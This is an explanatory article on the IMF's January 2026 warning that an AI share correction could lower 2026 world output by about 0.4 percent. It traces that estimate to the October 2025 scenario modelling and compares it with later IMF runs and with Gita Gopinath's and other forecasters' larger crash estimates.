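# The IMF's January 2026 warning that disappointing AI returns could slow the world economy

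## What Gourinchas said in January 2026

On 19 January 2026 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warned that share prices could fall if artificial intelligence (AI) did not bring the productivity and profit gains investors expected, and that such a fall could slow the world economy. He said a moderate drop in AI shares, together with tighter credit, could take about 0.4 percent off world output in 2026. On the same day the IMF raised its forecast for world growth, and the AI boom was one of its main reasons.

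The IMF is a lending organisation of 191 nations, according to Business Report's *Why the IMF is upgrading its global economic forecast for 2026* (2026). It also monitors its members' economies and publishes forecasts for them. Gourinchas directed the research department that produces those forecasts. Shalal's *IMF appoints Silvana Tenreyro as chief economist, head of research* (2026) reported on 7 July that Tenreyro would replace Gourinchas, who had returned to academia.

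### The forecast

The IMF publishes its main forecast report, the *World Economic Outlook* (WEO), in full each April and October, and releases shorter updates covering fewer countries in January and July. The IMF's January *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.3 percent in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2027, after an estimated 3.3 percent in 2025. The October forecast for 2026 had been 3.1 percent. Most of the improvement came from the United States and China.

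| Growth, percent | 2025 (estimate) | 2026 | 2027 | Change in 2026 forecast since October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 | +0.2 |
| United States | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | +0.3 |
| Euro area | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | +0.1 |
| Japan | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| China | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | +0.3 |

These figures are the IMF's *baseline*, or central forecast. Some of the assumptions behind it were bold. The economists assumed that trade policy would stay permanently as it was at the end of December, which gave an average US tariff of 18.5 percent, and that energy prices would fall by about 7 percent in 2026. They also expected the technology sector's momentum to slow somewhat, so the baseline already included a cooler AI boom, though not a collapse.

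The world growth figure was steady because opposing forces roughly cancelled out. Tariffs and trade uncertainty slowed growth. Investment in technology, including AI, raised it, as did government spending, lower interest rates and firms' rerouting of their supply chains. North America and Asia gained the most from the technology spending, and the euro area gained less.

### The boom behind the forecast

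A fairly small group of companies does most of the spending. Crédit Agricole's *artificial intelligence promise speculation and financial fragility* names the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, the cloud computing providers Microsoft and Oracle, and developers of language models such as OpenAI. The money goes into data centres and the advanced chips and electricity they need. In October 2025 Al Jazeera's *IMF says AI investment bubble could burst, comparable to dot-com bubble* (2025) put the outlay at hundreds of billions of dollars. By November 2026 projections for that year alone had reached nearly $1 trillion worldwide, according to IANS's *Gita Gopinath warns of correction in AI boom* (2026).

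Some of this money returns to the firm that invested it. One firm buys a stake in another, and the second places orders with the first. The IMF's economists said in January that such arrangements make it harder to see who owns a company and how much it is worth.

The IMF estimated that a pickup in technology investment and spending added about 0.3 percentage points to average annualised US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. (An annualised rate is the growth a quarter would produce if its pace lasted a full year.) The US economy grew 2.1 percent in 2025 as a whole, so the pickup was a useful contribution but did not account for most of the growth. On its own, it would not justify describing world growth as narrowly based.

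The IMF also based that description on trade and the stock market. American orders for chips and equipment added to exports from Asian economies, and strong trade in technology goods made up for slowing trade in much else. Shares in the "Magnificent Seven" US technology companies (Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Tesla, Nvidia and Meta) had pulled further ahead of the rest of the S&P 500 since the autumn. When share prices rise, shareholders feel richer and spend more, which economists call a wealth effect. The same few companies were therefore supporting investment, Asian exports and spending by American shareholders, so a disappointment in AI could hurt all three at once.

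In an IMF blog post on the day of the release, Gourinchas and Tobias Adrian, the IMF's financial counsellor, wrote that investment in information technology had reached its highest share of US output since 2001. Speaking that morning, Gourinchas called it an all-time high. The written claim is safer, because the same post describes the share as broadly similar to its level in the dot-com boom, the surge in internet stocks of the late 1990s.

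### The warning

The IMF's economists described the danger as a sequence of events under the heading "Narrow Base of Drivers Makes Growth Vulnerable". It begins when people decide they were too optimistic about what AI would do for productivity. Technology firms then cut their investment sharply, and companies in other industries spend less on adopting AI. Share prices go through a *market correction*, a marked fall after a period of high valuations. Unneeded equipment quickly goes out of date, and moving money and workers into other uses is slow and costly. Households that own shares lose wealth and buy less.

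The damage would then spread to other countries in two ways. Economies that specialise in exporting technology products would lose orders. The rest of the world would face tighter financial conditions, meaning that firms, households and governments would find it harder or more expensive to raise money. Adrian and Gourinchas added that even poor and heavily indebted countries with little exposure to technology would suffer, because they would export less and pay more to borrow.

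The IMF's texts discuss two ways AI could disappoint. The Update is mainly about productivity, or whether AI lets the economy produce more from the same labour and capital. The blog post emphasises profits, and the risk that AI firms might not earn enough to justify their share prices. The two need not go together. AI could make the businesses that use it much more productive while competition among the companies selling it kept their profits low. That would disappoint shareholders but not the wider economy, or not in the same way.

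According to the transcript of the IMF's *Press Conference on the Release of the January 2026 World Economic Outlook* (2026), Gourinchas said in his opening remarks that a moderate correction in AI share prices, if financial conditions tightened at the same time, could lower world output in 2026 by 0.4 percent. The figure came from a *scenario* in the October 2025 WEO, a model run that shows what would follow if certain shocks occurred, without predicting that they will. The Update attaches no probability to this scenario. Its economists offered the figure "as a reference" and called the effect on growth highly uncertain.

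Gourinchas described the loss as output 0.4 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The Update says instead that global growth "declines by 0.4 percent", which taken literally would only lower growth from 3.3 percent to about 3.29 percent, so Gourinchas's version is the one that makes sense. If the whole loss fell within 2026, growth that year would be roughly 2.9 percent instead of 3.3 percent, a drop of 0.4 percentage points. That would be a clear slowdown, though still some way from a world recession.

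The loss from disappointing AI returns was slightly larger than the other scenario losses he cited that morning. Higher tariffs, with some retaliation and broken supply chains, would reduce world output by about 0.3 percent in 2026, as would a loss of confidence in central banks, including the US Federal Reserve.

The IMF also estimated that if AI spread quickly and began to deliver on its promise, world growth could be as much as 0.3 percentage points higher in 2026, and between 0.1 and 0.8 points higher each year in the medium term. The 0.3-point gain and the 0.4-point loss for 2026 are not directly comparable, though newspapers tended to print them as a pair, which makes the possible gain and loss look nearly equal. The 0.3 is an upper limit for the year, while the 0.4 is the estimate for a moderate correction. Adrian and Gourinchas wrote that losses could be larger if share prices fell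 further, technology investment dropped more sharply and productivity also disappointed. Most of the gain from a success would come after 2026, so a comparison of that year alone leaves it out.

Gourinchas told the press conference that even a modest correction could spread widely. He said that many of the most important AI firms were not publicly listed, and that their borrowing could have consequences. The US stock market had also grown much larger relative to the economy, so a given percentage fall would wipe out more household wealth. Foreigners also owned far more American shares than before.

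A Bloomberg reporter, Alessandra Migliaccio, asked what the IMF was watching for signs that a bubble might burst. Gourinchas spoke mostly about debt. He said the firms investing in AI were on the whole quite profitable and had paid for much of their investment out of their own earnings. But the investment they planned for the coming years far exceeded their cash flow, so they would have to raise outside money, some of it by borrowing. He said the things to watch were rising debt, opaque financing, and who would bear the losses if prices fell.

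She asked the only question that morning about a fall in AI shares. Most of the others were about tariffs, oil or the outlook for particular countries. President Trump had just threatened new tariffs on European countries over Greenland, but the forecast could not reflect this because the IMF had frozen its data at the end of December.

### Brussels, Davos and the Financial Times

The IMF gave the warning at a press conference at the National Bank of Belgium in Brussels, on the opening day of the World Economic Forum in Davos. Four days earlier, in its *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026), the fund had scheduled the press conference for 10:30 a.m. local time. It had also said that its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, and her deputy, Dan Katz, would attend the forum from 19 to 23 January.

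Yoon (2026), in *IMF warns global economy could be shaken if AI boom falters*, summarised a Financial Times report for a Korean audience, including a remark by Gourinchas that compared the market with the dot-com bubble. PYMNTS's *IMF Sees Threat to World Economy if AI Falls Short* quotes him in English. "There is a risk of a correction, a market correction," he said, if the expected gains in productivity and profitability did not come. He added that the economy had not yet reached the "levels of market frothiness" of the dot-com years, though there was still reason for concern.

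Neither sentence is in the transcript of the Brussels press conference. PYMNTS places them at "a press briefing on the report", and other coverage suggests there was a second occasion. Reuters, in *AI Boom Rescues Global Growth from Tariff Disruptions* (2026), and Agence France-Presse, in the Inquirer's *IMF lifts 2026 global growth forecast but flags AI, trade risks* (2026), both quote Gourinchas telling reporters that the world economy was "shaking off the trade and tariff disruptions of 2025", an exact phrase that is also missing from the transcript. He probably briefed several news organisations separately, but it is still unclear on which occasion he made the "frothiness" remark.

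Yoon attributed the loss of 0.4 points to a decline in AI investment and technology shares alone, leaving out the general tightening of financial conditions that was also part of the scenario. Jiji Press' *IMF Raises 2026 Global Growth Forecast to 3.3 Pct* (2026) did the same, although it correctly traced the estimate to the October report. Reuters left out the number and instead reported Gourinchas as saying that the boom could push up inflation if it continued at its current speed.

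Gourinchas made the same point in Brussels in drier language, saying that any overvaluation of American shares "remains modest so far" compared with the dot-com bubble.

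## The IMF's estimate of a 0.4 percent loss

The IMF (2025) published the scenario behind the 0.4 percent figure in Box 1.2 of the October WEO, three months before Gourinchas cited it in Brussels. IMF economists Jared Bebee, Dirk Muir and Rafael Portillo wrote the box.

AI had only a small part in the October run. Bebee, Muir and Portillo called it Scenario A and built it from five shocks, most related to trade, inflation and public debt. They mention AI shares in only one sentence. At the October press briefing, the IMF cited a loss of up to 0.3 percentage points from one of the five shocks, a flare-up in trade tensions that disrupted supply chains. The three losses Gourinchas cited in January, from tariffs, weaker confidence in central banks, and AI shares and credit, are all parts of Scenario A.

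### The model

The economists ran Scenario A on the Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal model (GIMF), the IMF's computer model of the world economy. It has ten regions, including the United States, China and the euro area. To build a scenario, an economist starts from the baseline, changes something such as a tariff or the interest rate that companies pay, and calculates how spending, prices and interest rates in every region would adjust. The result is always a difference from the baseline. The economists add the shocks one at a time, in what they call layers, and can then say how much each contributes.

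The 0.4 percent estimate depends on the policy responses assumed in the October run. Central banks in the model cut interest rates when demand and inflation fall, which reduces the loss. The estimate already includes this effect, so the same shock would cause a larger loss if high inflation stopped central banks from cutting. Governments help only through automatic stabilisers, the taxes that fall and benefits that rise in a downturn without new legislation. Exchange rates float in most regions, but China keeps its currency fairly steady against the dollar.

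### The five shocks in Scenario A

The scenario begins with a permanent rise in US tariffs at the end of 2025, by 10 percentage points on average and by close to 30 points on Chinese goods. Supply chains also break down for a time. The industries most involved in world trade, which produce about a fifth of the world's value added, become 1 percent less productive in 2026 and 2027. According to the IMF transcript, Gourinchas said at the January press conference that this part of the scenario included some retaliation by other countries, but in the box, the economists assumed no retaliation.

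Next, people in many countries start to expect faster inflation. Expected inflation for the year ahead rises by 0.5 percentage points in the United States and by 0.6 points in emerging markets where inflation is already above target. Central banks respond by raising interest rates, and wages lag behind prices, so households can buy less. This shock alone lowers US output by about 0.4 percent in 2026. That figure is separate from the AI estimate, though the two are easy to confuse.

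Investors then begin to doubt that the world can absorb so much government debt. They demand a higher *term premium*, the extra yield for holding a long-term bond instead of a series of short-term ones. The premium rises by one percentage point in every region except China and stays up for ten years. The *neutral interest rate*, the rate after inflation that neither stimulates nor restrains an economy, also rises gradually and permanently, by up to half a point.

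AI enters the scenario with the fourth shock, a tightening of financial conditions that lasts two years. *Corporate spreads*, the extra interest that companies pay over a safe government bond, widen in 2026 by 50 basis points (half a percentage point) in advanced economies and China, and by 100 basis points in other emerging markets. There is also "a modest decline in equity prices in the US", which the economists attribute partly to a correction in AI stocks but do not quantify. The tightening is meant to amplify the other shocks, so the trouble begins with tariffs, inflation and debt rather than with AI.

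Last, foreigners become less willing to hold American assets, so the United States has to offer them returns up to 0.8 percentage points higher for twenty years. American output falls somewhat, but interest rates elsewhere come down, and the effects on world output roughly cancel out.

| Shock | Main assumption | World output in 2026, percent below baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs and supply chains | US tariffs 10 points higher, permanently | 0.3 |
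| Inflation expectations | Up by about 0.25 to 0.6 points in most regions for two years | 0.3 |
| Government borrowing costs | Term premiums 1 point higher for ten years, except in China | 0.6, together with financial conditions |
| Financial conditions | Corporate spreads 0.5 to 1 point higher, modest fall in US shares, for two years | Included in the 0.6 above |
| Demand for US assets | Required return up to 0.8 points higher for twenty years | About zero, implied by the total |
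| All five | | 1.2 |

### Tracing the number

The AI estimate does not appear in the box. Bebee, Muir and Portillo combined the rise in government borrowing costs with the tightening of financial conditions in both their text and their chart. They estimated that the two together would reduce world investment by 3 percent and world output by 0.6 percent in 2026. The chapter's separate passage on the danger of an AI bust contains no output figure either.

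The January figure is consistent with this total. If financial conditions account for 0.4 of the 0.6, government borrowing costs account for the other 0.2, and the pieces still add up to 1.2. The IMF's staff presumably have the separate results and could take the 0.4 directly from them, but outsiders cannot check the split from the published box. Rounding alone means the government-debt share could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.3 percent.

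A later run raises some doubt about the split. *Global Prospects and Policies* (2026), the first chapter of the IMF's April 2026 WEO, models a smaller and temporary rise in term premiums, of 0.3 to 0.5 points in advanced economies and 0.75 to 1 point in emerging markets, and estimates that it lowers world output by 0.3 percent in the first year. It is odd that a larger and much longer rise lowered output by only about 0.2 percent in the October run. The two runs differ in design, so the comparison does not prove the split wrong, but I would treat the 0.4 percent as approximate.

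The IMF also changed its description of the shock between October and January. A modest fall in US shares, due only in part to AI, became "a moderate correction in AI stock valuations" in the January Update and in Gourinchas's remarks. Both still mentioned tighter financial conditions, but AI now came first in the description instead of last. In the October run, companies all over the world pay more to borrow, including many with no connection to AI. This may well account for most of the loss, although the January order suggests that falling AI shares cause most of it. The IMF has not published how much of the 0.4 percent comes from share prices and how much from higher borrowing costs.

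### From lost output to lost growth

In the first year, a 0.4 percent loss of output is nearly the same as a 0.4-point fall in growth, because the shock does not change the previous year's output. If the world produced 100 units in 2025, it would produce 103.3 in 2026 on the January baseline. A 0.4 percent loss would reduce that to about 102.9, so growth would be about 2.9 percent instead of 3.3 percent.

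However, the economists measured the loss against the October baseline, which had growth of 3.1 percent in 2026. Subtracting 0.4 points from that gives 2.7 percent. The 2.9 percent figure depends on assuming that the same shock would reduce output by the same percentage on the slightly higher January path, which seems reasonable for a revision of 0.2 points. Either rate would be slow compared with the average of 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019.

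If output stayed 0.4 percent below the baseline throughout 2027, growth that year would match the IMF's 3.2 percent forecast, but from a lower starting point. Growth would fall short of the forecast again if the gap widened, and exceed it if the gap closed. In Scenario A as a whole, the gap widens in 2027. The merged layer also leaves output about 1.5 percent lower in the long run. The permanent rise in interest rates is the more obvious cause of that loss, since a two-year squeeze on credit is unlikely to lower output permanently.

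The effect on 2026 growth also depends on when AI shares fall, because annual growth compares average output in one year with average output in the year before. Suppose they fell at the start of October 2026 and output immediately dropped to 0.4 percent below the baseline and stayed there. Only one quarter of 2026 would be affected, so output for the year would be about 0.1 percent lower and growth would still be 3.2 percent. Most of the loss would appear in 2027, when growth would be about 2.9 percent instead of 3.2. In practice, spending takes time to react, which would push even more of the loss into 2027. The estimate for 2026 was therefore going out of date as the year passed, even if the risk itself had not changed.

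The loss is a little under $500 billion if world output is roughly $120 trillion a year at market exchange rates. This conversion is rough because the IMF's headline growth rate weights countries by output adjusted for local prices, which gives more weight to fast-growing economies such as India. At market exchange rates, the IMF expected world growth of 2.8 percent in 2026, half a point below the headline figure.

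### The run in which AI does better

Gourinchas's estimate of a possible gain comes from the same box. In Scenario B, Bebee, Muir and Portillo combined a return to low tariffs, less uncertainty about trade policy and larger benefits from AI than the baseline assumed. For AI, the scenario assumes that several countries, above all the United States and China, invest somewhat more in computing equipment and software. It also assumes that as businesses adopt AI, *total factor productivity*, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, rises by about 0.8 percent worldwide over ten years. The economists placed that increase at the lower end of existing estimates.

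World output is about 0.3 percent higher in 2026 as a result, and world investment rises by an additional 1.5 percent over 2026 and 2027. The productivity gain would be less than a tenth of a percent a year if it arrived evenly, so most of the 0.3 percent gain in 2026 presumably comes from the extra spending on equipment and software. In the long run, Scenario B raises world output by about 2 percent, and 1.4 percentage points of that come from AI.

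The 0.3 gain comes from more AI investment and better productivity, while the 0.4 loss comes from more expensive credit and lower share prices, with no separate cut in AI investment and no change in productivity. The two figures therefore do not describe the success and failure of the same thing. In a true opposite of the AI layer in Scenario B, firms would cancel data centres and productivity would grow more slowly than in the baseline. The October box contains no such run.

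### The odds of very slow growth

The box also gives probabilities from a separate exercise, which used a different model covering the Group of Twenty large economies. The economists ran the model repeatedly with the kinds of shocks that had hit those economies in the past, then adjusted the results to match the IMF's separate assessment of financial risks. They found a probability of about 25 percent that world growth would fall below 2 percent in 2026. They put the chance of a United States recession that year, defined as annual growth below 0.8 percent, at about 30 percent.

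These odds cover bad outcomes from any cause, so they don't measure how likely an AI disappointment is. The 0.4 percent loss by itself would leave growth at 2.7 percent even on the lower October baseline, well above the 2 percent line. All five shocks together would cause a loss of 1.2 percent, reducing growth from 3.1 percent to about 1.9 percent.

By April 2026 the IMF had raised the probability of an American recession to about 35 percent, using a slightly different threshold of 1 percent growth. It left the probability of world growth below 2 percent at 25 percent. That probability would normally have fallen as the year passed and the forecasters got more data, but the economists said it hadn't because the risks in the rest of the year were greater. They had also given extra weight to the oil shocks of the 1970s because of the war in the Middle East, so readers can infer little about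 AI from the new odds.

### What the October run left out

Scenario A leaves out several ways an AI disappointment could do damage. Investment falls only because financing becomes more expensive, not because technology firms conclude that their data centres will never be profitable and stop building them. The scenario also includes no loss of productivity from AI falling short, and only a "modest" fall in American shares rather than a crash. Adrian and Gourinchas (2026), in *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom*, expected such additional losses to be concentrated in regions that depend heavily on technology, such as the United States and Asia.

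In the October report's chapter on risks, the IMF also described a much worse outcome. It warned that an AI bust "could rival the dot-com crash of 2000–01 in severity" and that recovery could be slow, because so much capital would have gone to the wrong firms. The chapter gave no estimate for a bust that severe, only for a milder one, and that was the figure available when Gourinchas needed one for January.

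There is still a good case for using the estimate, because a cautious figure with known assumptions can be more useful than a frightening one based on guesses. Adrian and Gourinchas put the possible overvaluation of American shares at only about half that of the dot-com years, and on that reading a moderate correction was the natural thing to model. The figure also comes from the same scenario as the tariff and central bank estimates, so the three are easy to compare. An ordinary setback in the stock market, with somewhat tighter credit, would cost about as much as a new round of tariffs. The loss from a crash is harder to estimate because it would depend on which lenders failed and who had to sell what, and the IMF had complained that much of the industry's financing was opaque.

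The argument is weaker when the estimate is used for planning rather than illustration. In October the IMF advised governments to prepare for a small set of "severe but plausible" alternatives to its central forecast. The 0.4 percent scenario is plausible but not severe, so a finance ministry that relied on it to gauge the risk would prepare for too little.

### The IMF's later estimates

In April 2026 the IMF published a run that did begin with AI, called "AI Disappoints, Risk Off Ensues". "Risk off" is what traders call a rush out of risky investments. In this run, investors lower their expectations of what AI will do for productivity, and firms cut their technology investment sharply. Total investment in the United States falls 3 percent below the forecast in 2026, which undoes the recent surge. American shares lose 20 percent and shares elsewhere 15 percent. World output is 1.2 percent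 lower in 2026, three times the loss Gourinchas cited in January.

| | October 2025: financial conditions layer | April 2026: AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| US share prices | "Modest" fall, no figure | Down 20 percent |
| Shares elsewhere | No figure | Down 15 percent |
| Separate cut in technology investment | No | Yes |
| Corporate spreads, United States | Up 0.5 points | Up 0.75 points |
| Corporate spreads, other advanced economies and China | Up 0.5 points | Up 0.5 points |
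| Corporate spreads, other emerging markets | Up 1 point | Up 0.75 to 1 point |
| Higher government borrowing costs | In a separate layer | Included |
| Loss of world output in 2026 | 0.4 percent, as cited in January | 1.2 percent |

The total happens to equal that of Scenario A, but tariffs and inflation expectations play no part in it. The IMF attributed 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the loss to the cut in AI investment, 0.6 to 0.7 percent to lower asset prices and tighter credit, and 0.3 percent to higher term premiums. A weaker dollar did not change the global total because it helped American exporters at the expense of others.

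The middle figure is the closest match to the January estimate, but it is at least 50 percent larger. Outside the United States, corporate spreads hardly differ between the two runs, so most of the extra loss probably comes from the larger fall in share prices and its wealth effect. In the April run, consumption falls by 1 percent of output in the United States and by 0.5 to 0.7 percent in other countries.

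Cancelling data centres directly lowers American output by 0.3 percent in the first year and 0.6 percent in the second. The direct effect is limited because the United States imports much of the equipment, so factories in Asia lose some of the business, and output there falls by 0.2 to 0.4 percent. With all effects included, the United States loses 1.5 percent of its output in 2026, the euro area 1 percent and China 0.3 percent. China loses less partly because its currency weakens along with the dollar.

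The economists modeled a 20 percent fall in American shares, which is about half the size of the fall after the dot-com bubble burst and so not the worst case. They also did not subtract any productivity that AI had failed to deliver, because their April forecast had not included direct productivity gains from AI.

The IMF modelled an AI bust again for its October 2026 report. According to *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) that draws on the Wall Street Journal, world growth in 2028 would be as much as 1.3 percentage points lower if AI fell short or AI firms earned far less than investors expected. The IMF also considered two other scenarios. In one, AI raises productivity, world growth is strong and inflation stays under control. In the other, AI delivers on its promise but chip makers cannot keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise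 and growth suffers before the gains arrive. The IMF stressed that the bust was not a forecast and did not say which scenario it thought most likely.

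## The view that a crash would cost much more

Since autumn 2025, Gita Gopinath has warned of a fall in American shares more than twice as large as the 20 percent drop in the IMF's April simulation. She was the IMF's chief economist before Gourinchas, served as its second-in-command until 2025 and now teaches at Harvard.

### Gopinath's $35 trillion

In October 2025 Gopinath wrote an essay for The Economist, which the Catalan newspaper Ara reprinted in English as *What if the AI bubble bursts* (2025). She calculated that if American shares fell as far as they did after the dot-com boom, American households would lose more than $20 trillion, roughly 70 percent of the country's 2024 gross domestic product (GDP). Foreign investors would lose more than $15 trillion, or about 20 percent of the rest of the world's GDP. In the dot-com crash they lost around $2 trillion (roughly $4 trillion in today's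 money), which was less than 10 percent of the rest of the world's GDP at the time.

She then estimated that the drop in Americans' spending would cut consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by 2 points. GDP growth would fall by less mainly because consumption is only about two-thirds of American GDP, and presumably also because some of the lost spending would have gone on imports. The US economy grew by 2.1 percent in 2025, so losing 2 points would almost stop its growth. This estimate did not yet include any fall in investment.

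A summary of the American radio programme The Indicator from Planet Money (2025) describes the assumed crash as a fall of 50 to 60 percent over two years. That fits her total of $35 trillion. If $20 trillion is 70 percent of GDP, $35 trillion is a little over 120 percent. The stock market is worth 226 percent of GDP, so the loss would be somewhat more than half its value.

This calculation is much simpler than the IMF's. Gopinath multiplied a loss of wealth by the amount that spending falls for each dollar lost, and her figures imply a little under 3 cents of GDP per dollar (2 divided by 70). By May 2026 she had raised her estimate. In a speech at a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conference, *The Third Wave* (2026), she put the loss from the fall in wealth alone at 2.5 points of US GDP, which she said would mean a recession.

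In a Financial Times article that January, shortly before Gourinchas gave his warning, Gopinath had explained why shares might fall so far. The Irish Times also published it, as *Don’t be fooled — everything has changed for the global economy*. She thought the technology would probably be transformative but had doubts about the profits. She wrote that every prompt costs money to answer, and that subscriptions at $20 a month would not cover both that cost and the race to build infrastructure. Investors had already punished Meta for planning to spend much more on AI without the revenue to match.

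In a World Economic Forum (2026) podcast, recorded in Davos the same week as Gourinchas's press conference, she said it was difficult to see how all these companies could earn enough in such a competitive market to justify their share prices. She said a crash could start if tariffs or strong demand forced the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to surprise investors by raising interest rates, as it had before the dot-com crash because it was worried about inflation. In Atlanta she named another possible trigger, a shock like the one in January 2025, when AI shares fell after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap model.

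These are reasons to think a crash is possible, but she gave no probability for one. The $35 trillion is an estimate of the damage if a crash happened.

### What a fall in shares does to household spending

A household whose retirement account has shrunk usually saves more of its income to make up the loss, and puts off buying a car or a new kitchen. Shops and builders then take in less and hire fewer people, so workers have less to spend too.

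Americans have a lot of room to cut back in this way. In late 2025, The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark global recession* noted that households were saving less than before the pandemic because they had become wealthier. AI-related assets accounted for nearly half the increase in their wealth over the previous year.

If American shares were worth 226 percent of GDP, roughly their recent level, a 20 percent fall would wipe out wealth equal to about 45 percent of GDP. In Gopinath's estimate, households bear $20 trillion of a $35 trillion loss, or 57 percent, and each dollar they lose lowers GDP by about 2.9 cents. On those figures, the fall would reduce GDP by 0.74 percent. In the dot-com era, when American shares were worth 132 percent of GDP, the same fall would have reduced it by 0.43 percent.

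| Percent of US GDP | Shares worth 226 percent | Shares worth 132 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost in a 20 percent fall | 45.2 | 26.4 |
| Households' part (57 percent) | 25.8 | 15.1 |
| Lost GDP, at 2.9 cents per dollar | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The same percentage fall would therefore cost about 70 percent more now that the market is larger relative to the economy, provided that ownership and spending habits stay the same. The 57 percent split is inferred from Gopinath's two loss estimates, not measured directly from ownership data.

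The Economist's figures imply a cut close to the first result. The magazine put shares at 21 percent of household wealth, so a 20 percent fall in shares would reduce that wealth by about 4 percent. It estimated that an 8 percent loss of wealth would cut spending by 1.6 percent of GDP. At the same ratio, a 4 percent loss would cut spending by about 0.8 percent of GDP.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. A 20 percent fall would lower world output by slightly less than 0.2 percent through reduced American consumer spending alone, about half the loss Gourinchas cited in January. The rest of that loss would have to come through other channels or from a bigger fall.

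The cents-per-dollar figure is the weakest part of the calculation because share ownership is so uneven. Pringle (2025) reports in *America is ‘flirting with recession’ if tech investment slows* that Adam Slater, lead economist at the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, told clients that around 60 percent of American families own shares. Higher-income households have most of the exposure. They may barely change their spending after a bad year in the market, but they account for 45 to 50 percent of consumer spending, so even a small change would matter.

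### Cancelled investment and Asian exports

Technology firms would also build less. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2025), a Paris-based group of mostly rich countries, warned that lower expectations of AI could weaken or even halt investment in data centres. Weaker share prices would reduce investment further by making it more expensive to raise money for new projects.

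Economists disagree about how much a drop in AI investment would hurt the United States. Marieke Blom, chief economist at the Dutch bank ING, estimated that about a third of American growth was related to AI investment, according to GlobalMarkets' *US and world economy at risk from AI bust* (2025). Slater calculated that without technology investment the economy would barely have grown in the first half of 2025. But The Economist expected the effect on consumers to be far larger than the effect of any drop in AI investment, because much of that investment goes to chips from Taiwan.

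Part of the disagreement may be about how to account for imports. Cancelled orders for imported chips reduce investment and imports by the same amount, so American GDP does not change. An estimate that counts all the equipment without subtracting the imports overstates how much the economy depends on AI. The small direct loss in the IMF's April run fits The Economist's view.

Chip exporters would lose those orders, though. Gopinath said in Atlanta that the war in Iran should have hit South Korea's economy hard, but it was booming because of its chip exports. She attributed the huge rise in Taiwan's trade entirely to the AI cycle. If the orders stopped, several economies that looked healthy would slow considerably.

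These exporters might lose on price as well as volume. In its December 2026 forecast, the OECD found that since 2024 the boom has pushed up the prices of AI components, power equipment and building materials whose supply cannot grow quickly (reported by 冯, 2026, in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险*, for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai). This has concentrated profits in a few producers and let some exporting countries buy more with their earnings. A bust would presumably reverse both effects.

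### Foreign owners of American shares

According to Gopinath's Atlanta speech, foreigners held about $41 trillion of American equities, equal to 44 percent of the combined GDP of all other countries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the share was about 20 percent. *Addressing Global Imbalances* (Phillips, Gopinath and Lane, 2026) traces the figure to US Treasury data. The Economist put foreign exposure at only $18 trillion.

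The difference affects how much to trust the estimate of $15 trillion in foreign losses. A fall of 50 to 60 percent would cost foreigners $9 trillion to $11 trillion on the smaller count and more than $20 trillion on the larger, so her figure matches neither. The larger count probably includes the stakes that foreign companies own in their American subsidiaries. If a Japanese carmaker's American factories lost value on paper, few Japanese households would spend less as a result. The smaller count is therefore the better guide to how much foreigners would cut their spending.

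Even so, the effect could be large. If people abroad cut their spending at the same rate as Americans, a loss worth 20 percent of GDP would lower output outside the United States by almost 0.6 percent. Together with the 2 percent loss in the United States, lost wealth alone would lower world output by about 0.9 percent. This figure is a rough extension of Gopinath's numbers, not one she has published. It is likely too high, since pension funds and companies hold many of these shares and do not cut spending the way families do.

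The same mechanism would make the United States look less indebted. Foreigners own far more in America than Americans own abroad, and the gap equalled 90 percent of US GDP in 2025. Gopinath explained that only about 50 percentage points of this came from borrowing, and that the rest arose because American shares did so much better than others. A crash would shrink the gap sharply, at the expense of the foreigners who owned the shares. Forbes (2026) concluded in *Monetary Policy and Global Imbalances* that the gap's growing dependence on share prices had raised the risk of "a painful adjustment through international wealth effects".

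The cost of a crash to foreign investors would depend partly on the dollar. Suppose a German investor holds $100 of American shares and they fall by 40 percent. If the dollar rises by 10 percent against the euro, as it might when nervous investors look for safety, the investor loses 34 percent in euros. If it falls by 10 percent, the loss is 46 percent. Gopinath wrote in The Economist that foreigners could no longer count on the dollar rising in a crash. It had weakened in 2025 when most people expected tariffs to strengthen it, and political pressure on the Fed was making investors uneasy.

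There is also some doubt about how the old safety mechanism worked. GlobalMarkets reported that Brad Setser of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has found that foreign investors pulled money out of the United States during the 2008 crisis. The dollar rose because traders who had borrowed dollars to invest elsewhere were closing those positions.

### Borrowing costs in poor countries

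Adrian and Gourinchas had warned that even poor countries with little exposure to technology would pay more to borrow. Investors who lose money in New York tend to sell their riskiest holdings, including bonds from poor countries. Georgieva of the IMF said in October 2025 that a sharp correction would "make life especially tough for developing countries", according to Curran in *World economy faces triple risk of tariffs, AI bubble and soaring debt*.

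The damage builds up slowly, because a government pays the higher rate only on new debt. Suppose a government owes 60 percent of GDP and replaces a fifth of its debt every year. If its borrowing rate rises by one percentage point, as in the IMF's October scenario for emerging markets, its interest bill grows by 0.12 percent of GDP in the first year. If the rate stays high until the government has replaced all its debt, the extra cost reaches 0.6 percent of GDP a year, which is a lot for a government that already struggles to pay teachers.

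A weak dollar would help many poor countries, because they owe debts in dollars and those debts become easier to repay when the dollar falls. An indebted African government would therefore fare better if the dollar fell, although that outcome would hurt European shareholders most.

### Other forecasters' scenarios

Several forecasters have modelled a bust in which these effects occur together. Oxford Economics published two scenarios in October 2025. In the first, technology investment slows and share prices fall, mostly in the United States. American growth drops to 0.8 percent in 2026, which Slater called "flirting with recession", and world growth falls from 2.5 to 2 percent. In the second, shares elsewhere also fall about as much as they did in 2002, and world growth is 1.7 percent. GDP in Taiwan, South Korea, Vietnam, Malaysia, Mexico and Canada is at least 1.5 percent below the forecast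 by 2027.

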